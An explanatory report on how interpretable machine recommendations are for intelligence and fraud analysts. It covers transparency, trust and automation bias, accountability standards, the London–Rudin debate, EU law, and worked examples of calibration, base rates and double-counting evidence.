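# Interpretability of Machine Recommendations: Transparency, Analyst Trust and Bias

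## What does a machine give an analyst, and what makes it interpretable?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model gives the outputs it gives. A model here is a program that derived its rules from past examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. Many of the most accurate models, especially deep neural networks, contain too many interacting numbers for anyone to read, and researchers are working on ways to make these models or their outputs understandable. The problem is especially serious for analysts, who weigh evidence, including machine outputs, and answer for the resulting judgement. They work in intelligence agencies, in the fraud departments of banks and retailers, and in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for intruders.

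### What reaches the analyst

A machine may give an analyst a ranking of what to look at first, a recommendation, a probability or a written summary, and it often gives several of these at once.

Intelligence analysts mostly want help with volume. In *AI and expertise*, an essay for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin writes that policymakers delegate observation and interpretation to an intelligence service because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations. The service now collects more than its staff can read. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, estimates in its guidance *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) that going through everything available would take millions of analysts. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues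 held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials across the British government. Participants thought AI was most useful for triage, summarising long texts, and detecting trends too complex for a person to spot.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the CIA's deputy director expected AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, these assistants are meant to help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people continue to make the important decisions.

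A security analyst receives something closer to an instruction. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), Microsoft's account of its own product, describes a tool that summarizes each incident and drafts an incident report. The tool also suggests a grade for the incident, an action to take in response, and similar past incidents.

Fraud analysts work from scores. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a working system that scores card transactions from 0 to 1000. It automatically approves those under 500 (82.1% of transactions) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the remaining 15% or so, where the score is least conclusive, plus some transactions that the client's own rules select. Their screen shows the score, the transaction details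 and, in some versions, an explanation of the score. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) proposes using a large language model, a program that generates text, to explain in writing why one payment scored differently from similar past payments. A conventional program then checks the text against the recorded evidence before returning it.

The type of system that *ARMS* (2020) describes separates the model's score from the recommendation. The model takes the features of a transaction, **x**, and produces a score ŷ between 0 and 1, typically the probability of fraud given those features, P(y = 1 | **x**). A separate list of rules, f(**x**, ŷ), then determines whether to accept the transaction, raise an alert or decline it. One rule might accept any transaction with ŷ below 0.5, while another might raise an alert for any transaction above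 a certain amount, whatever its score. When both apply, an order of priority determines which one prevails. An analyst may therefore receive a transaction because the model scored it high or because somebody in the bank wrote a rule about large sums, and an explanation of the model alone covers only the first case.

### An invented example

Suppose a bank's model screens 10,000 transfers a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. The model scores each transfer, the bank's rules flag some, and an analyst reviews those and decides whether to release the money. The example is fictional, but a 1% fraud rate is plausible. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020) uses an online retailer's data on about 9.3 million payments, 2% of them fraudulent. Because fraud is so rare, a worthless model that flagged nothing would still classify 9,900 of the 10,000 transfers correctly,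 so the analyst can learn very little from a high accuracy figure alone.

Suppose a machine flags a transfer of £4,800, sent at two in the morning to a payee the customer added an hour earlier. The analyst sees a score of 0.83, the words "review this transfer" and the transfer's place near the top of the queue. If the score is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, about 83 in 100 transfers with that score turn out to be fraudulent.

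*FAA Framework* (2025) notes that fraud departments usually feed the results of investigations back into the detection system, either as new rules or as data for retraining the model. If an analyst accepts a machine's mistake, that mistake can therefore end up in the training data for the next version.

### Interpretability, transparency, explanation

The one-line definition of interpretability leaves open what the understanding is for. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, went through the machine-learning literature and found that authors called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and wanted interpretability for reasons that had little to do with one another. He lists five:

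- trust in the model;
- clues to cause and effect, where the model itself has learned only correlations;
- transferability, meaning that the model will hold up in conditions unlike those of its training;
- informativeness, meaning that a human decision-maker learns something useful beyond the bare output;
- fair and ethical decisions.

On his account, they all involve a gap between what a model is scored on, usually its error rate on test data, and what people care about once it is in use. People ask for an interpretation because the test score doesn't capture everything that matters.

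Lipton's article is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment, but its point matters in practice. At the fictional bank, showing the analyst five similar past transfers may help her decide about the £4,800, but it would not help a compliance officer who needs to know whether the model penalises customers with foreign surnames. Both might reasonably ask for "an interpretable model" and mean different things. Lipton argues that anyone who claims interpretability should first define it and then show that the model or method meets that definition.

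He also separates two routes to understanding. One is transparency, or a grasp of the mechanism, which he divides into three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic* transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, one can prove that training converges on a single solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

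A model can be transparent at one of these levels and not at another. No one can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a large decision tree. Even a readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. These examples undercut the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

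The other route is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an already trained model that is not readable in itself. The explanation may be a sentence, a picture or a set of similar cases. Lipton observes that people explain themselves in the same way, since nobody can inspect a colleague's brain and the process that produces a decision may differ from the one that produces the reasons given for it. Such an explanation can be useful and still be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model actually computed.

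Practitioners use "transparency" and "explainability" more loosely. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. They define transparency as attempts to give people relevant information about how a model works, which include documenting the training procedure, analysing the training data and releasing code, as well as explaining single outputs. They define explainability as any attempt to provide insight into a model's behaviour.

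That wider sense of transparency is more useful for analysts, who need to know a system's track record as well as its mechanism. In this sense, an organisation is transparent when it discloses how a system was developed, how it works and how well it performs. Interpretability depends instead on what a person understands. The bank could publish the model's entire code without helping the analyst understand it, and Bhatt and colleagues say the same of code releases and ordinary users.

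Writers on security work tend to link explanation with transparency. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues draw on interviews with six defence intelligence analysts to argue that a system must both explain its outputs and let the user inspect its underlying processes, so that the user can verify its goals and constraints. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes the main challenge in its guidance as matching what people understand and expect of a system to how it performs. On that view, an analyst who could predict where the bank's model fails would have much of what she needs, even if she could not follow its calculations.

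### The whole model and the single case

Global transparency is information about how a model behaves across all cases. At the bank it might be a two-page document stating that the newness of the payee and the size of the transfer carry the most weight overall, that the training data cover two years of domestic payments, and that the model misses more fraud on business accounts than on personal ones. A local explanation describes why the model gave one particular output. For the £4,800 transfer, it might be that the new payee raised the score most, the hour raised it a little, and the customer's long record with the bank lowered it.

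Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. The size of a transfer may matter greatly across 10,000 transfers but hardly at all in this one. And the analyst could read local explanations all week without discovering the model's weakness on business accounts, because the frauds it misses never reach her queue.

Bhatt and colleagues describe three kinds of local explanation. The first identifies the feature of the case that mattered most to the output, the second identifies the training example that mattered most, and the third identifies the smallest change to the case that would have altered the result. For the transfer, the third might be that the rules would not have flagged the payment if the customer had added this payee a month ago.

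In the interviews, organisations reported deploying only local explanation methods, not global ones. One organisation, which serves financial institutions, planned to average its local explanations over classes of customer, such as everyone who had been refused a loan. Another had tried to combine its explanations across 100 million frames of video, but found the result meaningless because it averaged the importance of pixels from different pictures. The local explanations were read mostly by the engineers who had built the models and wanted to find faults before release. In some organisations, loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators also received them.

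The sample was small, most of the organisations with deployed explanations belonged to a single non-profit partnership, and the interviews are more than six years old, so the proportions may well have changed. The findings are still a reason not to assume that analysts use an explanation method just because it is widely used.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trustable AI*, an article on naval intelligence from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), takes its definition of trust from experimental psychology. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trustworthiness is a system's property of deserving trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's output, and it is appropriate when the person follows correct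 outputs and overrides wrong ones.

Decision-makers can trust an AI system too little or too much, and Hughes and colleagues sketch a hypothetical case of each. In the first, decision-makers disregard one system's output because a different system recently failed in a much-publicised case. If the system they ignore is a good one, they have discarded sound evidence. In the second, an early AI-enriched report predicts an imminent attack, and the prediction continues to influence decision-makers' view of the threat after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. If a poor model produced the warning, they are following it against better evidence. The tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong is called automation bias.

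Analysts' reliance on a model can also differ from their trust in it. An analyst with two hundred alerts to clear by evening may follow a model she has little trust in because checking takes time, while another may trust the model highly and still check every flag. Asking people how much they trust a system therefore doesn't measure how they use it.

Lipton asks what trust in a model requires. A person who hands over control has reason to care which cases the model gets right, as well as how many. If trust meant only confidence that the model performs well, a good enough test record should be enough, and interpretability would add nothing. If the bank's model errs only on transfers that would also fool the analyst, she loses nothing by deferring to it. But if it errs on transfers she would have judged correctly at a glance, her supervision is worthwhile, even when the model's overall record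 is better than hers.

Whether a system deserves trust depends in large part on its reliability and robustness. A reliable system performs correctly and consistently under the conditions its builders had in mind. A robust system continues to perform correctly when conditions change or when someone tries to deceive it. Bhatt and colleagues found one organisation that measured the robustness of its detector of violent and adult images. It calculated the smallest alteration that would let each image in a test sample evade the detector, then averaged the results.

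A model can do well on data like its training data and still fail on other data, often because it has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In Lipton's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection of pictures, so the classifier learns to label anything orange as a basketball. It scores well on held-out pictures from the same collection, but it would label an orange as a basketball too.

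## Why must a machine's recommendation be open to the analyst's inspection?

The usual argument for interpretability in analytical work rests on accountability. It has four steps:

- An analyst answers for the judgement she signs.
- To answer for it, she must weigh the evidence behind it and state the limits of that evidence.
- She can neither weigh nor challenge a recommendation that arrives without reasons.
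- A machine's recommendation must therefore come with reasons that she can examine.

Intelligence services already require human analysts to weigh evidence and state its limits. An argument for inspection based on this requirement is easier to defend than the claim that nobody can weigh a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. People sensibly rely on many things they cannot explain.

### The duties of a human analyst

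In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which produces intelligence assessments for ministers. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq the following March, and investigators afterwards found no evidence that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. A committee under Lord Butler reported in July 2004 that the dossier had not made the JIC's warnings about the limits of its intelligence clear enough, and called this a serious weakness.

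The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), the official response to Butler, repeats another of the committee's criticisms. To protect a source, officials had not shown one important secret report to the defence intelligence experts who could have commented on its credibility. Those experts were in roughly the position of an analyst with an opaque model, because other people vouched for a conclusion whose basis they could not examine. After the review, the JIC began to include a box in its assessments describing the extent and depth of the intelligence behind them. The government also set up a standing team to challenge draft assessments.

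Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, shared Butler's criticism of the dossier and gave examples. The dossier's drafters had written that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within one to two years if it obtained fissile material and other essential components abroad, but they had not addressed how likely that was. The inquiry asked anyone writing a similar document to describe how robust their evidence is and to separate what they know from what they believe.

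Hughes and colleagues trace Britain's current analytical standards to these two investigations. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office the government created in response to Butler, maintains these standards. According to PHIA (2025), an assessment should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. To make their work auditable, analysts keep a fully referenced version, with notes on the main evidence for each judgement and any contrary information that affects it. They also record their methods. To be objective, they should be able to name events that would contradict their hypothesis and should word each judgement so that evidence could prove it wrong.

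American analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues it, and according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* the director approved the standards again in June 2023. The text in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with small later amendments. It lists five standards, the last of which contains nine rules of tradecraft. Under these rules, analysts must:

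- describe the quality and credibility of their "sources, data, and methodologies";
- explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and why;
- separate intelligence from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong;
- assess plausible alternative explanations;
- support every judgement with relevant information and coherent reasoning.

The other four rules cover relevance to the reader, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy and the use of visual material.

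Neither document mentions AI, but a model is a method, and an analyst may cite its output to support a judgement. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turned the nine American rules into a scorecard for AI systems.

Suppose a model flags a cargo ship as probably carrying missile parts. If an informant had made the claim, the analyst could ask how he knew, what he stood to gain and whether someone might have given him a false story. ODNI lists access, motivation and possible deception among the factors that affect a source's credibility. For the model, she would ask what data it used, how old they were, and whether a shipping company could have falsified them. If she can see only the flag, she can report it, but she cannot say which assumptions her judgement depends on or what would change that judgement.

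These standards apply to intelligence assessments. A fraud analyst at a bank has no equivalent standards, although she may have to explain to a customer, a manager or a regulator why she held someone's money.

### Where opaque models strain the standards

Hughes and colleagues described how AI could put each of the British standards at risk. Some of the problems come directly from opacity. A model's output may combine sources of very different reliability, and an analyst who cannot separate them will struggle to be clear or objective about the evidence, or to leave a record others can audit. The difficulty grows when one model's output becomes another's input, or when a biased model influences which data an agency collects next. The new data then share the model's bias, and the model assigns higher confidence to its predictions on them. Opacity may also threaten independence, because analysts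 who cannot see how a system works may be less inclined to challenge it.

Some problems would remain even if every output came with a perfect explanation. A model that selects documents for an analyst may keep selecting the same kinds of material, leaving relevant evidence elsewhere unread. Explanations of its choices do little to reveal the documents it left out. An analyst may also ask a badly framed question and get an irrelevant answer.

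The standards can also conflict. Checking a model's output by hand takes time, which makes it harder to deliver a timely assessment. Hughes and colleagues also argue that refusing to use AI could itself breach the standards if AI can demonstrably find things that other methods miss, because an assessment should draw on all relevant information. An analyst who ignored a good but opaque model could explain her reasoning more easily, but her judgement might be worse.

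The researchers ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior British officials to see how readers of assessments react to AI output. In a scenario about election security, the officials received outputs from a fictitious but technically plausible classifier. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models they could not interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. A minority asked for technical detail, such as how developers had trained and evaluated the models. The officials generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish the cause. They thought its output could justify an investigation but not, by itself, high-stakes action.

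This was one exercise in early 2024, and the participants knew that researchers were watching them. It is evidence of what officials demand before they will act, but they might demand the wrong things. The officials scrutinised AI-based intelligence much more closely than they usually scrutinise other sources, which could reflect sound caution or mere unfamiliarity. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as AI becomes familiar. If that happens without any improvement in the models, it will not mean that the models have become more trustworthy.

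### Who answers for the model?

The accountability argument depends on the analyst remaining responsible when a machine does part of the work. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the analyst who produces an assessment does remain ultimately responsible for evaluating measures such as the model's accuracy and error rates, and for allowing for the model's limits in her conclusions. Participants in their research generally thought that the decision-maker would often need to know only that AI was used. If so, the analyst may be the last person in the chain who can notice that a model is unsuitable.

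That is a heavy burden for one analyst, who seldom has the time or the data to test a model's error rates herself. Elsewhere in their report, Hughes and colleagues assign the same duty to the "intelligence function" that produces the assessment, which could mean a whole organisation. They recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence assessment, and a technical team in each organisation to approve a system for a specific problem. When they wrote, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for its AI systems.

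It makes more sense for the organisation to answer for whether the model works well enough for the task, and for the analyst to answer for how she uses its output in each case. She then needs to know what the testers found, where the model tends to fail, and enough about the individual output to notice when something is wrong. Without that information, she would be blamed for mistakes she had no way to catch.

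### Is tested accuracy enough?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that a doctor can answer for a prescription without knowing how the drug works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Medicine also has a long record of plausible theories about mechanisms that turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful testing is often a better guide than an explanation, and that a blanket preference for explainable systems could harm patients if it led hospitals to reject more accurate ones. He instead recommends rigorously validating a system's accuracy on a particular task and limiting its use to that task.

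If London is right, the analyst can weigh a recommendation that comes without reasons. At the fictional bank, a calibrated score of 0.83 gives her good grounds for holding the £4,800, even if she doesn't know which features produced it. The accountability argument fails to distinguish reasons to rely on the model, such as its record in tests, from reasons why this particular transfer looks fraudulent. A person can answer for many decisions with only the first kind.

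Research on statistical prediction strengthens the objection. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of a formula or table. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better than the experts in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. An analyst who insists on understanding every recommendation before she follows it may therefore make more mistakes than one who defers.

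Hughes and colleagues cite this literature for the claim that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions. That claim goes further than the study by Grove and colleagues, who compared formulas with experts but did not test experts who had a formula's help. The research also gives little support to opaque tools, because the experts lost to formulas that, in most cases, were simple enough to write on a sheet of paper and read.

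Even a very accurate formula can miss something that a person knows. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book began this research, gave the standard example. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we have just learned that he broke his leg. Anyone sensible would override the formula. At the bank, the customer might have telephoned that afternoon to say that she was about to pay a new builder. Whether the analyst should discount the score depends on whether the model already included that call. To find out, the analyst needs only a list of the model's inputs, not a full account of its workings.

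Experts tend to override formulas too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, warned that they see too many cases as exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Seeing a model's reasons gives the analyst a chance to correct it, but it also gives her more ways to talk herself out of a sound recommendation.

The comparison with medicine is also weak where a system can't be tested on many similar cases. Researchers usually test a drug on many people with the same illness and measure the results before it reaches patients. A bank can test a fraud detection system in a similar way, because it processes thousands of transfers a day and usually learns within weeks which ones were fraudulent, although fraudsters change their methods in the meantime. But an intelligence service that wants to know whether a particular government will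 invade its neighbour has few comparable past cases and may never learn whether some of its earlier judgements were right, so it has no test record to use. London's argument doesn't cover such a case, since he makes reliance conditional on validation for the task at hand.

### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use models that people can read, instead of building an opaque model and adding an explanation afterwards.

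Much of Rudin's case is that a readable model need not be less accurate, although many developers assume that a more complicated model will be more accurate. She argues that when the data consist of well-defined, meaningful features, such as a person's age or the size of a payment, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data carefully. She also argues on theoretical grounds that for many problems, a large number of different models achieve almost the same accuracy, and that such a large set probably contains a simple one.

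Rudin's main example comes from American criminal justice. Courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and it may draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues trained a model on data from Broward County, Florida, and obtained a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences. The rules predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does, though neither is especially accurate. Anyone can apply the rules by hand, and a judge can see exactly what went into the prediction.

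Rudin gives several reasons why an added explanation is a poor substitute:

- An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases.
- Someone who cannot see which facts a score already includes will find it hard to combine the score with facts from outside the data.
- Complicated scores hide clerical errors. She describes a prisoner whose parole application failed after someone entered wrong information in his COMPAS assessment.

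Testing a model on thousands of correctly recorded cases doesn't protect a person whose own record contains a mistake. If the bank's system has the wrong date for a payee, the score for a transfer to that payee may be badly wrong while the model's overall accuracy barely changes. An analyst who sees "new payee" among the reasons for the score can check the date.

Rudin's argument is less persuasive for text, images and sound. Her claim about equal accuracy mainly concerns data with meaningful features, and a single pixel or word has little meaning alone. She describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, so readable designs are possible for this kind of data too. But nobody has produced a short list of rules that summarises ten thousand intercepted messages as well as a large language model does. For such tasks, an agency may have to use an opaque tool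 or go without one.

### When each side is right

London and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. London worries about giving up accuracy for the sake of an explanation, which a readable model of equal accuracy does not require. They disagree when the opaque model is clearly better. Rudin doubts that this happens often, and recommends that anyone who wants to sell an opaque model also report how well readable ones perform. Hughes and colleagues similarly advise intelligence analysts that using an opaque model is an unnecessary risk when an explainable method could fully answer the question.

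Tested accuracy can justify reliance on a machine when an organisation has many past cases with known outcomes, when the conditions of use resemble those of the test, and when somebody keeps checking that they still do. It helps if mistakes are easy to reverse. The bank meets these conditions fairly well when the machine sorts its queue so that an analyst reads the most suspicious transfers first. She will review the transfers near the top anyway, and the bank can check a random sample of the rest.

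The case for requiring a model to give reasons for its recommendation is much stronger when the analyst has information the model lacks, when an adversary may be manipulating the data, or when the decision is rare and has grave consequences. One example is an assessment that a foreign government carried out an attack. An average over past cases cannot establish who carried out this attack, and the analyst's readers will want to know why her conclusion could be wrong.

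Corroboration sometimes makes an explanation of the model unnecessary. If a model picks 40 documents out of 100,000 and the analyst finds a smuggling route described in three of them, her judgement rests on those three documents, and it no longer matters why the model picked them. Participants in research by Hughes and colleagues similarly accepted opaque systems early in the intelligence process, as long as the results were supported by reporting that people could interpret. But corroboration works only for what the model finds, so if it missed a fourth document that contradicted the other three, checking those three would not reveal it.

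An analyst needs something she can examine, but it doesn't always have to be the model's reasons for its output. Independent evidence for the same conclusion, or a test record from cases like hers, can also serve. For a rare and serious judgement, a test record will seldom be enough.

### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to information about machine recommendations, but its main provisions don't cover most of the analysts discussed here. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Under Article 13, a provider must design such a system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities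 and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that it postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles. For systems listed in Annex III, these sections will now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk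 systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of it before December 2027.

Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Intelligence agencies therefore have no duty under the Act to make their models interpretable. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so the high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover the bank's model either. They do cover some systems that police analysts use, because Annex III includes several uses of AI in law enforcement.

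Data protection law covers more of the private sector. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

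The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it may not help a customer if a human analyst has genuinely reviewed the transfer. It also does not give the analyst a right to an explanation. In intelligence and fraud work, her access to the reasons for a model's recommendation depends mostly on professional standards and on which tools her employer buys.

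## What does a machine's probability tell an analyst?

An analyst who cannot see a model's reasons often still gets a probability, such as the 0.83 next to the £4,800 transfer at the fictional bank. Depending on the data each model learned from, a score of 0.8 can mean an 80% chance of fraud at one bank and a 4% chance at another. The number still looks easier to use than an explanation, because she can compare it with other numbers and weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

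### Calibration

A calibrated model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every score, not only on average. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that calibration lets a model's users weigh mistakes in their own way. Suppose the bank considers a missed fraud ten times as bad as a needless delay. If the scores are calibrated, it should hold any transfer whose probability of fraud is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, because above that point the expected harm from releasing the money is greater than from holding it. The same calculation gives the wrong threshold if the scores are uncalibrated.

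Neural networks often produce uncalibrated scores. The network's last layer yields raw numbers, and a formula called softmax turns them into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Nothing in the formula ties these values to observed frequencies, even though they look like probabilities. Developers can correct the scores by learning an adjustment from cases not used in training.

Researchers use several measures of how good a model's probabilities are. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

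Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the model's probability of fraud for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the case was fraudulent and 0 if it was honest. A lower score is better. A probability of 0.83 adds about 0.03 to the sum if the transfer is fraudulent and about 0.69 if it is honest.

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares groups of cases instead. It requires sorting the cases into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and then adding up over the bins:

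ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

In this formula, |Bₘ| is the number of cases in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average score, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that turned out to be fraud.

Both measures can make a poor model look good when fraud is rare. A model that gave each of the bank's 10,000 daily transfers a score of 0.01 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.01, although it could not distinguish fraudulent transfers from legitimate ones. The ECE can also hide large errors in the highest scores, which matter most. Suppose 100 transfers score 0.9 on average but only 40 of them are fraudulent, while the other 9,900 score 0.005 on average and include 60 frauds. The ECE is only about 0.006, even though the scores in the top group, the only one an analyst reads, overstate the frequency of fraud by 50 percentage points. She would learn more from the record of past transfers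 with scores similar to that of the one she is reviewing.

### Noisy cases and missing data

A model may give a transfer a score of 0.5 because the known facts are not enough to classify it, however many similar transfers the model has learned from. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. The model may also give that score because it has learned from too few similar transfers to estimate the probability well, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

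A model might score two transfers at 0.5 even though the bank has much more evidence about one kind than the other. Suppose the bank has 1,000 past examples of a certain kind of domestic transfer, 500 of them fraudulent. A 95% confidence interval for the true fraud rate runs from about 47% to 53%. For payments through a service it has just begun to offer, the bank has only four examples, two of them fraudulent, and the interval runs from about 7% to 93%.

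More examples would soon narrow the range for the new service, so the bank might investigate every such payment for a month. For the domestic transfer, more examples would change almost nothing, so the analyst needs a new fact about that payment, perhaps from a phone call to the customer. A single score doesn't show her which case she faces, but a range or a count of similar past cases would.

### Base rates

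The base rate is the share of all transfers that are frauds, which is 1% at the fictional bank. Suppose the model flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest transfers. It then flags 90 of the day's 100 frauds and 495 of the 9,900 honest transfers. Of the 585 flagged transfers, 90 are frauds, or about 15%.

The probability that a flagged transfer is fraudulent depends partly on the base rate, the share of all transfers that are fraudulent. An analyst who hears that a model catches 90% of fraud may assume that a flagged transfer is 90% likely to be fraudulent, but 90% is the probability that the model flags a fraudulent transfer. Suppose the model also flags 5% of honest transfers. If 1,000 of 10,000 transfers were fraudulent, it would flag 900 of them and 450 honest ones, so two flags in three would be right. In intelligence work the base rate may be tiny. If 10 travellers in a million were dangerous,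 a model with the same error rates would flag nine of them and about 50,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 5,600 would be right.

The base rate can also distort the score itself. Developers often train fraud models on data with an artificially high share of fraud, because a model learns little about frauds from a handful of examples. Suppose half of the training examples were fraudulent and the model gives a new transfer a score of 0.8. The easiest way to correct this score is with odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 equals odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives:

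odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among frauds than among honest transfers. In the training data, the odds of fraud started at 1 to 1 and ended at 4 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Among the bank's real transfers, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 99, which is a probability of 4/103, or about 4%.

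This correction assumes that the training data and real life differ only in the proportion of fraud, so that frauds in one look like frauds in the other, and honest transfers in one look like honest transfers in the other. It leaves the order of the queue unchanged because it lowers every score by the same rule. A bank could therefore sort transfers by the uncorrected scores for years, with good results, and never notice that the scores were wrong as probabilities.

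### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose the transfer with the corrected probability of 4% came from a phone the customer had never used before. New devices are three times as common among frauds as among honest transfers, so a new device has a likelihood ratio of 3. The analyst notices the new device and triples the odds of fraud from 4:99 to 12:99, a probability of about 11%.

The model had already used the new device to calculate the score, so she has counted the same fact twice, and the probability is still about 4%. She would be right if the model had no information about the device and its other inputs were unrelated to it.

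The model's data often overlaps only partly with the analyst's evidence. The model may have no data on devices but may take into account that the payment came from an unfamiliar network, and new devices tend to appear on unfamiliar networks. The right multiplier is then probably between 1 and 3, but the analyst can't estimate it from the score alone. The same problem can arise when two models share data. If the bank buys a second fraud score from a supplier and both models use device data, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

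An analyst's judgement may not be independent of the machine's score either. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) investigates whether people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI displays. If it does, an analyst who sees a score of 0.83 before she reads the case may later treat her suspicion as extra evidence, even though part of it came from the score.

An analyst can therefore use a probability only if she knows what it refers to and which evidence it already includes. She needs to know which event it describes, such as a fraud confirmed by investigators or a customer complaint, and which group of cases it covers. The 15% applies to all flagged transfers, while a calibrated 0.83 applies only to those with that score, so both can be correct at the same bank on the same day. With a list of the model's inputs, she could see which facts are already included and avoid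 counting them twice.

### From scores to words

Intelligence analysts usually report probabilities in words. According to a UK government news story, Defence Intelligence developed a common vocabulary in the early 2000s, and analysts across the British intelligence assessment community now use an updated form, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these approximate ranges:

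| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

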